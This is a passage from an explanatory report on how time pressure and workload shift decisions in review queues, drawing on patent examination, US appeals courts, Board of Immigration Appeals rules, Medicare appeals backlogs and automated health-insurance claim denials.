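An operator can do the same by planting items with known errors in the queue, but each planted item takes as long to review as a real one. A third of the images in the experiment had known answers. At that rate, the insurer's six reviewers, who can handle 180 claims a day, would face 225 instead of 150. If one in ten of the claims they review is planted, the average wait triples, as it does when one in ten decided claims comes back as rework.

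## Natural experiments: which way decisions shift when time is short

Hurried reviewers miss more errors, which could mean approving too much or refusing too much. In the experiments, they leaned towards the AI's suggestion or the more common answer. In an office, approving and refusing rarely take equal work. One outcome may need only a signature, while the other needs a researched explanation that the applicant can challenge. It is plausible that when time is short, decisions drift towards the outcome that takes the least work to justify.

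Suppose an office receives 100 applications, of which 60 deserve approval. Reviewers with enough time reach a well-founded view on 90% of them, good and bad alike, and hurried reviewers on 60%. If the rule is to approve unless there is a reason to refuse, unhurried reviewers refuse 36 of the 40 bad applications and hurried ones refuse 24, so approvals rise from 64 to 76, and all 12 of the additional approvals are mistakes. If the rule is to refuse unless the reviewer has confirmed that the applicant qualifies, approvals fall from 54 to 36, and 18 more qualified applicants are refused.

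Two natural experiments, one on US patent examiners and the other on US appeals judges, make it possible to test the hypothesis.

### Patent examiners who lose time at each promotion

US law presumes that a patent application meets the requirements, so an examiner who can't set out a reason to reject it must grant the patent. Examiners spend an average of 19 hours on each application, reading it, searching earlier patents and publications (the *prior art*), writing any rejections and answering the applicant's replies. Rejecting an invention as obvious usually takes longest. No single earlier document describes the whole invention, so the examiner has to combine several and explain why doing so would have been obvious to someone in the field.

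Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used the fact that the Patent Office cuts an examiner's hours per application by 10 to 15% at each promotion. They matched 1.4 million applications resolved by July 2012 to about 9,000 examiners and followed the same examiners from grade to grade, which controls for fixed differences between them, such as leniency. Supervisors assign applications within a technical group more or less at random, so promoted examiners should not be receiving better inventions.

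The table shows the hours for applications in artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, and the change in the grant rate across all fields. GS-7 is a junior grade on the federal pay scale, and GS-14 is a senior one.

| Grade | Hours per application | Rise in grant rate since GS-7 | Rise after adjusting for years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 2.8 points | 1.2 points |
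| GS-11 | 35.1 | 6.4 points | 1.6 points |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 10.2 points | 3.2 points |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 13.5 points | 5.0 points |
| GS-13, signing some decisions alone | 25.3 | 16.1 points | 7.7 points |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | 19.0 points | 10.8 points |

Examiners granted 68% of applications overall. Depending on the adjustments, the grant rate rose by 9 to 19 percentage points, or 13 to 28%, as examiners' time fell by about half. The paper's figure of nearly 20% comes from a different calculation. If every examiner had as many hours as one at GS-7, the office's overall grant rate would fall by about 14 points, and it would issue 60,000 to 80,000 fewer patents a year. Restoring those hours would be expensive, because a GS-14 examiner would decide only about half as many applications.

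The kinds of rejection that declined fit the hypothesis. Between GS-7 and GS-14, the share of rejections based on obviousness fell by 4.4 percentage points, from an average of 45%. In granted patents, the examiner's share of prior art references, as opposed to the applicant's, fell by 4 percentage points, which suggests that examiners searched less. Rejections that need no search, such as those for lack of usefulness or unpatentable subject matter, did not fall. Examiners who had simply become more lenient would probably have made fewer rejections of every kind.

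Promotion also brings more independence. Examiners in the upper part of GS-13 can sign some of their decisions without a senior colleague's review, and those at GS-14 can sign all of them. Frakes and Wasserman reply that grant rates also rose at earlier promotions, which don't formally change supervision. But once they adjust for experience, 5.8 of the 10.8 points come at the two promotions that change supervision, so lighter supervision may explain part of the rise.

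### Were the extra patents worse?

A higher grant rate would be harmless if junior examiners had been rejecting good inventions, so Frakes and Wasserman checked whether owners renewed the patents. Because owners have to pay fees to keep a patent in force, they tend to let worthless ones lapse. Patents that examiners granted at GS-14 were 21 percentage points less likely to be renewed after four years than patents the same examiners granted at GS-7, and 42 points less likely after eight.

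The drop in the renewal rate is too large for the extra patents alone to explain. If the grant rate rises from about 54% at GS-7 to 73% at GS-14, the extra patents make up about a quarter of those the senior examiners grant. Even if owners had renewed none of the extra patents and all of the others, the renewal rate would have fallen by only about 26 points. Either hurried examination also weakened patents that the office would have granted anyway, or the estimate reflects some other difference between the two groups. Later inventors cited the GS-14 patents about as often as the GS-7 ones, but less often than those from the middle grades.

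A later version of the paper uses a better test, comparing US decisions with those of European and Japanese examiners, who apply similar requirements but spend more resources on each application. Frakes and Wasserman found that after a promotion cut a US examiner's review time, inventors who received US patents from that examiner were less likely to also win protection in Europe and Japan. This makes it more likely that examiners were approving inventions they would have rejected with more time.

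### Time pressure or learning?

Lemley and Sampat (2012), in *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes*, found that experienced examiners cite less prior art, grant more patents and more often grant them without any rejection. These examiners may grant more because they are better at their job. The study compared different examiners at one point in time, using about 10,000 applications filed in January 2001. It couldn't separate experience from promotion, or rule out that the examiners who stay in the job are the more lenient ones.

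A more specific version of the objection concerns the *examiner's amendment*, a change to the claims that the examiner writes with the applicant's agreement so that the office can grant the patent without a round of rejection and reply. An examiner who knows the field can see at once which change would make an application acceptable. *Empirical Essays in Innovation Economics*, Wilson-deGrazia's (2019) doctoral thesis, reports joint work with two colleagues on these amendments, later published as *Examination incentives, learning, and patent office outcomes* (deGrazia, Pairolero and Teodorescu, 2021). The three researchers conclude that learning accounts for most of the rise in approvals at the examiner's first decision, without a loss of quality, and that it shortens the wait for a patent.

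If this is right, a quick approval by a senior examiner can be a sign of skill. But the finding concerns approvals at the first decision, while Frakes and Wasserman measured whether an application ever became a patent. The thesis also found that examination quality differed between junior examiners and those at GS-14, the grade where the rise in grants is largest.

The timing of the rise also counts against learning as the main cause. Frakes and Wasserman found that the grant rate jumped at each promotion and then levelled off or declined, whereas learning should raise it gradually. Examiners who had spent nine years or more at GS-14 granted about 7 points less often than when they first reached that grade. Experience seems to make examiners better at finding grounds for rejection, until the next promotion leaves them less time to do so. The decline is best established at GS-14, because few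 examiners stay that long at lower grades.

Frakes and Wasserman (2020), in *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, studied drug patents using the exact dates of examiners' promotions, which reduce the time they have for each application. Companies patent a drug's secondary features, such as the way a patient takes it, as well as its active ingredient, and these secondary patents can delay cheaper generic versions. After a promotion, the secondary patents that an examiner granted were 10 percentage points less likely to be valid, by the paper's measures. Validity returned to its earlier level within a year. The fall shows that examiners made worse decisions when they lost time, and the recovery suggests that they learn to work at the faster pace. If an office repeatedly cuts its reviewers' time, they may never fully adjust.

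Promotions had no such effect on patents for active ingredients. Chemical structures are easier to search for and judge, so the examiners probably had enough time for them even after the cut.

In February 2010 the Patent Office gave every examiner two extra hours per application, and the validity of secondary drug patents rose. Examiners got this time without being promoted, so the change separates the effect of time from that of seniority better than promotions do. But it affected all examiners at once, and other changes at the office that year may have contributed to the rise.

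The same paper estimates that 50% more examination time would reduce the share of invalid secondary drug patents by 10 percentage points. For one year's reviews, this would bring generic drugs to market a combined 18.5 years earlier, or about one year earlier for each of 19 products. The estimated savings for drug buyers far exceed the cost of the extra examiners' hours, but the Patent Office pays for those hours even though most of the cost of mistakes falls on patients and insurers.

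### Appeals judges with too many cases

A party that loses in a US federal trial court can appeal to a regional appeals court, called a circuit court, which has to act on every appeal. Between 1990 and 2008, annual appeals rose from about 41,000 to 61,000, but Congress created no new circuit judgeships. Two appeals judges, John Gibbons and Richard Posner, suspected that their courts had begun to defer more to trial judges as a result.

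Here too, upholding a ruling takes less work than reversing it. Another appeals judge, Ruggero Aldisert, warned that courts may uphold some rulings because "a reversal will require a time-consuming, researched opinion". Judges can also avoid considering an argument by deciding that the losing party failed to raise it properly in the trial court. This saves time and usually favours the side that won at trial.

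Reversals became rarer over the decades as caseloads rose, but this proves little about the effect of workload, because weak appeals may have multiplied faster than strong ones. Huang (2011), in *Lightened Scrutiny*, avoided this problem. From 2002, the immigration appeals board decided cases faster, which sent many more to the circuit courts. The Second Circuit, which includes New York, and the Ninth, which includes California, received most of them, and their caseloads rose by more than 40%. Huang excluded the immigration cases and studied civil appeals from the trial courts, such as disputes over contracts, injuries or copyright. Immigration appeals bypass the trial courts, so they could affect these civil cases only by taking up the appeals judges' time.

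Three years into the surge, the share of civil appeals in which the court overturned at least part of the ruling had fallen from about 10% to about 6% in the Second Circuit, a drop of two-fifths, and from about 13% to about 9% in the Ninth, a drop of almost a third. The share stayed roughly flat in the other circuits.

The Second Circuit had also faced an earlier crisis. By the spring of 1998, five of its 13 seats were vacant, which left 63% more cases per active judge, before counting help from semi-retired and visiting judges. Reversals fell as the vacancies built up and rebounded after the Senate filled four seats that year. Politics can't easily explain this pattern, since both the departures and the new appointments increased the share of judges chosen by Democratic presidents.

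Huang also checked whether the mix of civil cases had changed. The number of civil appeals declined smoothly, as it did in other circuits, and the fall in reversals remained after excluding cases involving people without lawyers or the federal government. Counting appeals by filing date instead of decision date gave the same pattern, which makes it less likely that the courts had merely decided their easy cases first and left the likely reversals for later.

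The court records don't identify individual judges, so they can't show how the change came about. Clerks may have screened cases differently, or the courts may have heard less oral argument. It is also unclear whether the decisions became worse. An appeals court is useful partly because it has more time to think than a trial judge. Huang argues that deferring may be sensible when the court loses that advantage, and that forcing overloaded judges to overturn more rulings could introduce new errors. But for a party that appealed, the chance of winning depended on how many unrelated cases had arrived. Other circuits applied the same written standards, so nobody could have seen the difference by reading the opinions.

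### The replication and its limits

Howell (2026), in *Does Judicial Capacity Affect Appellate Outcomes?*, repeated Huang's analysis with the same court records and obtained the same estimates. Howell also checked CourtListener, a public database of court opinions, and found that the number of reversals in the Second Circuit stayed flat throughout the vacancy crisis and the immigration surge.

The first result confirms Huang's calculations, but it isn't independent evidence because it uses the same records. The second doesn't refute them, because CourtListener has nearly all the precedent-setting opinions but far fewer of the routine rulings. If reversals in precedent-setting cases did stay level, the drop in reversals would have been in the routine cases, where a judge in a hurry can most easily uphold the ruling. The database is too incomplete to confirm this.

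Howell also tested whether extra judges raise the reversal rate, using more than 700,000 opinions from 24 state appeals courts between 1970 and 2024. Each additional judgeship was associated with a rise of 0.5 percentage points in the reversal rate, which averaged about 27%, but the margin of error runs from a fall of 0.31 points to a rise of 1.31. For an expansion of six judges, the range is from a fall of about two points to a rise of about eight, which includes both no effect and an effect larger than Huang's.

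Only four of the courts added four or more judges at once, and the software that classified the opinions disagreed with a human reader on about 14% of a sample of 100. New judges may also decide differently from existing ones for reasons unrelated to workload. The best evidence on courts is therefore still Huang's, which covers two circuits and two periods of overload.

### The easier answer or the more common one?

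In both cases, the outcome that takes less work is also the more common one. Examiners grant about two-thirds of applications, and the two circuits upheld roughly nine civil rulings in ten. If reviewers had fallen back on the usual answer, as the students sorting blood cells did, their decisions would have shifted in the same direction. Howell's study started from this explanation, that busy judges use the high rate of upheld rulings as a shortcut.

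The patent evidence gives some reason to think that the amount of work a decision takes matters too. Obviousness is the most common ground for rejection, and examiners raised it against 72% of applications. A reviewer guessing the usual answer would have no particular reason to raise it less often, but one short of time would, because it takes the most work. The drug patents also fit this explanation, because validity fell only where judging an application takes more searching and argument.

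A stronger test would use a queue in which the rarer outcome is the easier one, or an office that changed how much explanation one outcome requires while its caseload stayed the same. Neither the patent study nor the court study had such a change. The hypothesis is well supported for patent examination, plausible for appeals, and still a prediction for most other queues.

When time is short, the later work that affects a reviewer's decision is the work that will come back to that same reviewer. In a footnote, Frakes and Wasserman consider why hurried patent examiners don't write vague rejections instead of granting patents. Even a weak rejection takes longer to write than an approval, and the applicant will answer it, which takes more of the examiner's time later.

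In a benefits office, whether time pressure favors paying or refusing claims can depend on who handles appeals. Suppose a reviewer needs eight minutes to pay a claim, because the file must show that the claimant qualifies, and five to refuse it with a standard letter. If 20% of refusals lead to an appeal that takes the same reviewer 30 minutes, a refusal takes 11 minutes on average, and a hurried reviewer has a reason to pay. If another team handles the appeals, a refusal takes the reviewer only five minutes, and the incentive reverses. Sending appeals to a separate team makes them more independent but removes a reason to get the first decision right. The office could offset this by reporting successful appeals back to the reviewer and requiring a specific reason for every refusal.

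### Deadlines for drug reviews

A deadline can create time pressure even when the workload is manageable. Under a 1992 US law, drug companies pay fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which agrees to review their applications within a set time. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and co-authors reported in 2008 that approvals cluster just before these deadlines, and that drugs approved then later had more safety problems, such as market withdrawals and new warnings, than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data and the conclusion. Carpenter and other colleagues reported the same pattern in 2012.

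The bunching is easier to interpret than the safety problems. Those problems may have arisen because reviewers cut short their discussion of doubtful drugs to meet the deadline. But doubtful drugs are also more likely to need the full review period, and they would be riskier however long the review took. Promotions and immigration appeals changed how much time reviewers had without changing the cases they reviewed, whereas the time a drug spends under review depends partly on the drug.

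If the FDA misses one of these deadlines, the application stays pending. The agency can also meet a deadline without approving the drug, by sending the company a list of deficiencies. Deadline pressure can therefore affect the decision, but no drug reaches the market just because time ran out.

### When the law decides for the reviewer

Some statutes do fix the outcome when an office misses its deadline. Two examples make silence an approval:

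- Under the EU's merger rules, a merger counts as cleared if the European Commission doesn't decide in time.
- Under California's Permit Streamlining Act, a development project can count as approved if the public agency misses its deadline, provided that the public has had the required notice.

Two others let the applicant treat silence as a refusal:

- Under the US Federal Tort Claims Act, someone who claims compensation from a federal agency can treat the claim as denied after six months without a decision, and then sue.
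- In England, someone who applies for planning permission can appeal if the council misses its deadline, as if it had refused.

In a steadily overloaded queue, a deadline limits the backlog in the same way as people giving up. Suppose an office receives 100 applications a week, can decide 80, and takes the oldest first. The backlog grows until the wait reaches the deadline, and from then on 20 applications a week expire without a decision. A longer deadline only delays the point at which applications start to expire. If expired applications are approved automatically, the office approves a fifth of its applications unread, which may harm neighbours or competitors. If they are not, a fifth remain undecided, and the applicants have to go to a court or an appeals body, which has its own queue.

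The rule also changes what a hurried official does just before the deadline. If silence means approval, an official with unresolved doubts has to refuse to prevent it, so auto-approval can produce hasty refusals. If silence counts as a refusal that the applicant can appeal, doing nothing is easier, and the applicant may never learn the reasons. But a deemed refusal at least gives the applicant a decision to challenge, which someone whose application stays pending may not have.

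The EU AI Act has no comparable rule for a review that nobody has had time to do. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that overseers can understand a system's limits, stay alert to the tendency to trust it too much, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

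Neither article sets a minimum time per case, a maximum number of cases per person or a staffing level. An operator could argue that appointing a trained person with the power to say no meets the requirements, even if that person has ten seconds for each decision. The better reading is that oversight at that speed isn't effective and that "necessary support" can reasonably include time, but a regulator or court would have to set the minimum.

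Article 14 sets one number, a minimum of two reviewers for certain systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features. They must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. If each check takes as long as before, a team can process half as many matches.

The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties to most high-risk uses from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, so the start date may change.

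## Case reports: immigration appeals, Medicare appeals and health insurance claims

Patent examiners and appeals judges who ran short of time still decided every case. In three other American systems, many people got an outcome that no reviewer had properly considered, or waited so long that the delay itself harmed them. For years, immigration and Medicare appeals arrived much faster than officials could decide them. It is less clear whether health insurance claims formed a queue at all.

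### Immigration appeals: two backlogs

When a US immigration judge decides whether someone may stay in the country, the losing side can appeal to the Board of Immigration Appeals. The Board is part of the Executive Office for Immigration Review (EOIR), the Justice Department office that also runs the immigration courts. A person who loses at the Board can take the case to a federal circuit court, but the government cannot.

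The Board received fewer than 3,000 appeals and motions in 1984, more than 14,000 in 1994 and more than 28,000 in 1998, according to EOIR's *Appellate Procedures for the Board of Immigration Appeals* (2026). Receipts grew by about 17% a year over that period.

EOIR responded by making each decision quicker. From 1999, a single Board member could uphold a judge's ruling without writing an opinion, a procedure called *affirmance without opinion*. The Board's output rose by 50% in fiscal 2001. From 2002, the member had to use this procedure whenever the result was correct, any errors were harmless, and the issues were either covered by precedent or too slight to need an opinion. Formally this was still a review, since the member had to conclude that the judge had reached the right result. But many people who lost appealed to the federal courts, which caused the surge that Huang used to study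 appeals judges.

Whether individual appeals moved faster is less clear. In 2012 the Justice Department's inspector general found that EOIR reported an average of 54 days for appeals decided by one member, while the whole process took 372 days. EOIR had begun counting at different points for different kinds of review, so its published average left out most of the wait.

Between fiscal 2015 and the end of fiscal 2025, the number of cases pending at the Board of Immigration Appeals rose from 37,285 to 202,946. The Justice Department expanded the Board to 28 authorised members by 2024, then cut it to 15 in 2025. The Executive Office for Immigration Review defends the cut by comparing two quarters of fiscal 2025. In the first quarter, 28 members decided 8,405 cases. In the fourth, 10 to 13 permanent members and six temporary ones decided 11,473.

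Output per member therefore at least doubled, from about 300 decisions a quarter to between 600 and 720. That is 10 to 12 decisions each working day, or roughly three-quarters of an hour for each if members did nothing else. The totals show that the number of members had not been limiting output, but not whether the faster decisions were as good or how much of the work the Board's staff attorneys did.

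At the pace of that fourth quarter, the Board would need about 4.4 years to clear its backlog even if nobody filed another appeal. The Board kept up that pace and completed nearly 46,400 cases in fiscal 2026, its highest total in 20 years (EOIR, 2026). But the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, in *Amica Center for Immigrant Rights v. Executive Office for Immigration Review* (2026), quoted former immigration judges who estimated that roughly 400 new appeals arrive each day. If they meant working days, about 100,000 appeals arrive each year, utilisation is about 2.2, and the backlog grows by more than 50,000 a year.

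Much of this load comes from the immigration courts, EOIR's other queue. They completed nearly 974,000 cases in fiscal 2026, also a record, after EOIR hired more than 300 permanent judges in a year. If one in ten of those decisions is appealed, that alone produces about 97,000 appeals. Clearing a backlog at the first level moves part of it to the second unless the second level's capacity also grows.

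### Dismissal as the default

In February 2026 EOIR issued an interim rule that made dismissal the default for new appeals. A single Board member dismisses each one "without further consideration" unless the member refers it to the full Board. A majority of the permanent members must then vote, within ten days of the appeal's filing, to hear it. Otherwise the appeal counts as dismissed and the immigration judge's decision stands. The rule also cut the time for filing an appeal from 30 days to 10, except after most asylum denials, and barred any argument that the notice of appeal left out.

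The default favours whoever won before the judge, so it can also defeat an appeal by the government. For someone appealing a deportation order, it works as an automatic denial.

Appeals can avoid the default, but the process for doing so has limited capacity, like the exceptions office in Naito's scheme. Suppose 15 members divide 400 appeals a day among themselves, spend ten minutes on a first look at each, and refer one in ten to the full Board. The first look would take each member almost four and a half hours. If every member then spent ten minutes on each referred appeal before voting, that would take another six hours and 40 minutes. The total is more than 11 hours a day, with no time left for the 200,000 older appeals. Members would have to refer far fewer appeals or spend much less time on each.

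They would also have little to review. Immigration judges often give their decisions orally, and under the rule EOIR would prepare a transcript only after the Board had voted to hear the case. A member who screened such an appeal would have the notice of appeal but not the judge's reasons in writing. EOIR states that the Board will consider the entire record before dismissing an appeal, but in these cases the review would probably be nominal.

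EOIR justifies the rule mainly by the size of the backlog. It argues that even with more resources and better management, the Board could not keep up with new appeals and also make real progress on the old ones. In support, it points out that the Board sustained only 123 of 55,065 appeals on the merits between October 2023 and mid-September 2025, or about one in 450. At three-quarters of an hour per decision, members spend about 340 hours for each appeal that succeeds. Meanwhile, appellants wait, sometimes for years, for a decision that almost always confirms the first one. Early dismissal lets people with good cases reach a federal court sooner, and EOIR argues that the law gives nobody a right to a full review by the Board. EOIR also reported that a new $900 fee had not noticeably reduced the number of appeals, perhaps because people can ask for a waiver.

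Critics accept that few appeals succeed but dispute what this means. Weiss (2026), a former deputy chief immigration judge, argues in *New DOJ Rule Makes Immigration Judge Decisions Final in Most Cases* that reversal rates are low because appeal bodies must defer to whoever heard the witnesses. He notes that federal appeals courts also reverse only a small percentage of cases. He adds that appeals keep judges across the country consistent, even when the Board upholds the decision. In his example, a judge disbelieves an asylum applicant because of inconsistencies in the testimony. The Board would seldom have reversed this finding, but judges learned from its rulings which inconsistencies matter.

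The figure of 123 counts only appeals that the Board sustained. It leaves out those the Board sent back to the judge, for example so that a person could apply for a new form of relief, and some of those people may have ended up staying. The Board was also overloaded. If hurried appeals judges uphold more rulings, as Huang found, the low success rate is partly a result of the backlog, so it is weak evidence that the dismissed appeals would have failed before a reviewer with enough time.

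Even if the one-in-450 rate is correct, it may justify a review when a mistake sends someone back to persecution. In Bartolucci and Vivo's terms, the cost of an error, K, is very high, and the rule's defenders have to show that the congestion cost is even higher.

### The court's ruling and the rule's return

Five non-profit legal organisations sued, and on 8 March 2026, the day before the rule was due to take effect, Judge Randolph Moss of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia struck down the default dismissal, the ten-day deadline and the bar on new arguments. EOIR had called these procedural changes, which an agency can make without asking for public comment. Moss held that they changed people's rights too much to count as procedural. He noted that EOIR's reasoning would also have allowed the Board to dismiss every pending appeal without consulting anyone, since that would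 have been efficient too.

The judge did not decide whether the rule's contents were lawful. *New BIA Procedural Rules* (Sury, 2026) explained to immigration lawyers that June that other parts of the rule stayed in force. Both sides now file their briefs at the same time, and the Board must decide within 90 days of receiving the last filing, or 180 days if three members hear the case. If the Board misses the deadline, its chairman must take over the appeal or send it to the attorney general, so a missed deadline does not by itself decide the case.

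EOIR then completed the missing step. It received 1,615 comments, according to Valdez (2026) in *United States to Reinstate Immigration Appeal Restrictions on December 17*, and on 17 November published a final rule that restores all three provisions. They apply to decisions that immigration judges issue on or after 17 December 2026. Six days after publication, the Board ruled that it has no power to accept a late appeal, however good the reason for the delay. Lerner (2026) points out in *The BIA Appeal Deadline Becomes 10 Days on December 17* that, together, the two changes leave a person who misses the ten-day deadline with no way to ask for more time.

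A short deadline is a form of admission control, and it will mainly keep out people who can't prepare an appeal quickly. Only a third of people in deportation proceedings in 2024 had a lawyer. Weiss points out that detained people may also struggle to get legal materials or a translation in time.

The load may move on to the federal courts, as it did after 2002. EOIR expects no significant increase in the share of people who go there. It reasons in part that the federal courts never see the cases that people win at the Board, so dismissing those cases can't add to the courts' work. But people who would have won at the Board will have a strong reason to go to court once their appeals are dismissed. Those who would have gone to court anyway will arrive within weeks instead of years. The courts will then review the immigration judges' decisions directly, without the Board having corrected any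 errors in them.

The rule covers only new decisions, so it does not directly help the people already waiting. If the courts uphold it, the Board can spend most of its time on the backlog, which would still take more than four years to clear at the present pace.

### Medicare appeals: auditors paid by the denial

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older and disabled people, pays most claims first and audits some of them later. By 2010 it was using private firms across the country, called *recovery auditors*, to find improper payments. The firms earned a contingency fee of roughly 9 to 12.5% of the improper payments they identified. They often targeted short hospital stays, arguing that the hospital should have treated the person as an outpatient, which would have cost Medicare less.

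A hospital that disagrees with a Medicare payment decision can appeal twice to Medicare's contractors and then ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge at the Department of Health and Human Services. By law the judge has to decide within 90 days. Requests for hearings rose from about 60,000 in fiscal 2011 to more than 384,000 in fiscal 2013, according to the federal appeals court in Washington in *American Hospital Association v. Burwell* (2016).

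The judges could decide about 72,000 appeals a year, so utilisation in 2013 was above 5. By mid-2014 more than 800,000 appeals were pending, about 11 years of work. The hearings office had already told hospitals that it would not assign their new requests to a judge for at least two years. It kept assigning appeals from individual patients. This was sensible triage, since a patient facing a large bill is usually in a worse position than a hospital.

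Medicare could take back the disputed money once a hospital had lost its second appeal, so the hospital went without the money while it waited for a hearing, just as if its claim had been denied. Weak appeals did not cause the backlog. In fiscal 2010, before the surge, judges ruled fully for the appellant in 56% of cases, according to the department's inspector general.

When a judge missed the deadline, the law let hospitals skip the hearing and go to the next level, an appeals council, and from there to court. Few wanted to, because the hearing was their best chance of winning and the council had its own backlog.

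In August 2014 Medicare offered to settle the disputes over short hospital stays in bulk, at 68% of what it would have paid. A hospital had to settle all its eligible claims or none. About 2,000 hospitals accepted, settling some 346,000 claims for roughly $1.5 billion. At 72,000 decisions a year, hearing those claims would have taken almost five years.

A settlement like this is a default outcome between approval and denial that pays strong and weak claims at the same rate. A hospital with strong claims gave up almost a third of the value of those claims, while one with weak claims got a windfall. A hospital that expected to win about 70% of its appeals lost little by accepting and got the money years earlier. Hospitals with the strongest cases had the most reason to refuse, so the appeals left in the queue were probably better than average and would take longer to decide.

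The American Hospital Association had sued in 2014 to make the department meet the 90-day limit. In December 2016 a district judge ordered it to clear the backlog in stages by the end of 2020. The department objected that it could comply only by settling huge numbers of claims whether or not they were valid, which the law did not allow. In 2017 the appeals court threw out the order and told the judge to consider whether compliance was possible. By then more than 600,000 appeals were pending. Missing the deadline had left the hospitals' claims denied, but holding reviewers to a deadline they can't meet creates pressure to approve claims by default.

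The backlog cleared after arrivals fell and capacity grew. Medicare restricted the audits of short stays and delayed the auditors' fees until a denial had survived the second appeal, which gave auditors a reason to avoid doubtful denials. In 2018 Congress raised the hearings office's budget from about $107 million to $182 million, and the office hired dozens more judges. The district judge then set a new timetable for clearing the backlog, which stood at about 427,000 appeals. When the timetable ended in September 2022, the department had cleared nearly all of them.

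The auditors collected a fee for each denial, while the hospitals and the hearings office paid most of the cost of disputing it. From the start, Medicare could have tied the fee to whether the denial survived appeal, which would have cost far less than eight years of litigation and a larger staff of judges.

### Health insurers: denials in bulk

Private insurers have less excuse for a backlog, because they choose which claims to question. In March 2023 ProPublica reported on the PXDX system at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. For each claim, software checked whether the patient's diagnosis was on a list of those for which Cigna considered the test or procedure necessary. If it wasn't, the software prepared a denial, and company doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this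 way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

At that speed, the doctors spent about 100 hours on the claims. At five minutes per claim, they would have needed 25,000 hours, the work of almost 80 full-time doctors for two months. The doctors reviewed the claims in name only, and their signatures mattered mainly because many states require a doctor to make such decisions.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PXDX was a simple sorting tool, that it covered low-cost tests and procedures, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody was refused care. But patients could still be left with the bill. According to ProPublica, Cigna expected only about 5% of people to appeal when it denied their claims.

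When few people appeal, an insurer can save money by denying claims, even if every denial is wrong. Suppose a claim is worth $100 and handling an appeal costs the insurer another $100. If 5% of people appeal and all of them win, each denial costs the insurer $10 on average, against $100 for paying the claim. In this example, denying claims saves money unless at least half of people appeal.

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023, and in March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed. Another group sued UnitedHealth over software called nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need nursing care after leaving hospital. The families alleged that the company cut off care when the estimate ran out, whatever the patient's doctors advised. In February 2025 a judge in Minnesota let their contract claims go ahead. Both judges ruled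 only on the patients' allegations and did not decide whether the insurers had broken the law.

Since January 2025, California has allowed only licensed clinicians to refuse care as medically unnecessary, though software may assist. Texas passed a similar restriction on automated refusals later in 2025. Arizona's law, in force from July 2026, requires the insurer's medical director to review each such denial personally and use independent judgment. Since 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, to consider each patient's circumstances. From January 2026, those plans must also answer ordinary requests for advance approval within seven days and urgent ones within 72 hours, and give a specific reason for any refusal.

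These laws make a refusal take more work than an approval, which software may still grant alone. When an insurer is short of doctors and has a deadline to meet, approving is easier, as it is for patent examiners. Their weakness is that they set no minimum time for a review. A doctor who signs after a few seconds has arguably broken the Arizona law, but an outsider would need the insurer's time records to prove it.

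In its WISeR pilot, scheduled to start in six states in January 2026, Medicare has technology companies screen requests for certain procedures. A clinician has to confirm each refusal. Medicare pays the companies a share of the savings, which gives them much the same incentive as the recovery auditors had.

### Appeals written by AI

Patients now have their own AI tools for writing appeals. Counterforce Health and Fight Health Insurance draft an appeal from the insurer's letter and the patient's records, and Claimable does so for a fee. Writing an appeal used to take hours and some knowledge of insurance policies, so most people didn't try. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that insurers on the federal marketplace, HealthCare.gov, denied 73 million in-network claims in 2023, or 19% of the total. People appealed fewer than 1% of the denials, and insurers upheld their decision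 in 56% of the appeals.

An appeals department built for that volume would have little room for growth. If people appealed 5% of those denials, insurers would receive about 3.7 million appeals a year, roughly ten times as many. Insurers generally have 30 days to decide an appeal about care a patient hasn't yet received and 60 days for care already given. If an insurer misses the deadline, the denial stays in place, but the patient can usually take the case to an outside reviewer or a court as though the insurer had refused again.

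Easier appeals could also make careless denials unprofitable. In the example above, an appeal rate of 50% removes the insurer's saving from denying claims. But insurers can use AI too, and if it cuts the cost of handling an appeal from $100 to $10, denying a claim stays cheaper than paying it until about 91% of people appeal. A tool that writes appeal letters also doesn't help patients who don't know they can appeal.

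The high success rates that such services advertise are weak evidence about denials in general, because people with strong cases are more likely both to appeal and to win. In Medicare Advantage, KFF found that patients and doctors appealed about 12% of refused requests for advance approval in 2023 and that plans overturned more than 80% of the refusals appealed. The refusals that were not appealed were probably better founded on average, but nobody outside the plans knows by how much.

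### A shortage of reviewers or a wish to save money?

An operator can blame its queue for a default that also suits it for other reasons. One test is to ask which default would have used the least reviewer time. Cigna could have paid its flagged claims without using any doctors. Instead it employed doctors to sign denials, so a shortage of doctors can't explain why denial was the default. Saving money is not in itself improper, since automatic payment would encourage unnecessary tests and raise premiums. But an insurer that denies claims to save money should defend its list of diagnoses on medical grounds, not by citing its workload.

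The same test doesn't settle the Board's case, because dismissing appeals takes less work than reviewing them and also speeds up deportations, which the administration wants. The backlog is real, and the record output suggests that EOIR was trying to reduce it. But the department cut the number of authorised members while the queue was near its peak, and the rule has no end date or backlog level at which ordinary review would resume. EOIR also gives a reason unrelated to workload, which is to offset the advantage that people facing deportation have because they can go to federal court and the government can't. The wish to reduce the backlog and the wish to speed up deportations probably both played a part.

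Medicare's wait looks more like a true queue. The department did not choose to miss the 90-day deadline, and denials stopped piling up when it had more judges and fewer audits. However, the auditors' fees were chosen to save money, and they led to most of the appeals.

Where records exist, the timing of denials can help show whether a shortage of reviewers causes them. If it does, the denial rate should rise when more cases arrive and fall when the operator adds staff or faster tools. If an insurer's denial rate stays the same after its reviewers get twice as much time, lack of time was not causing the denials.

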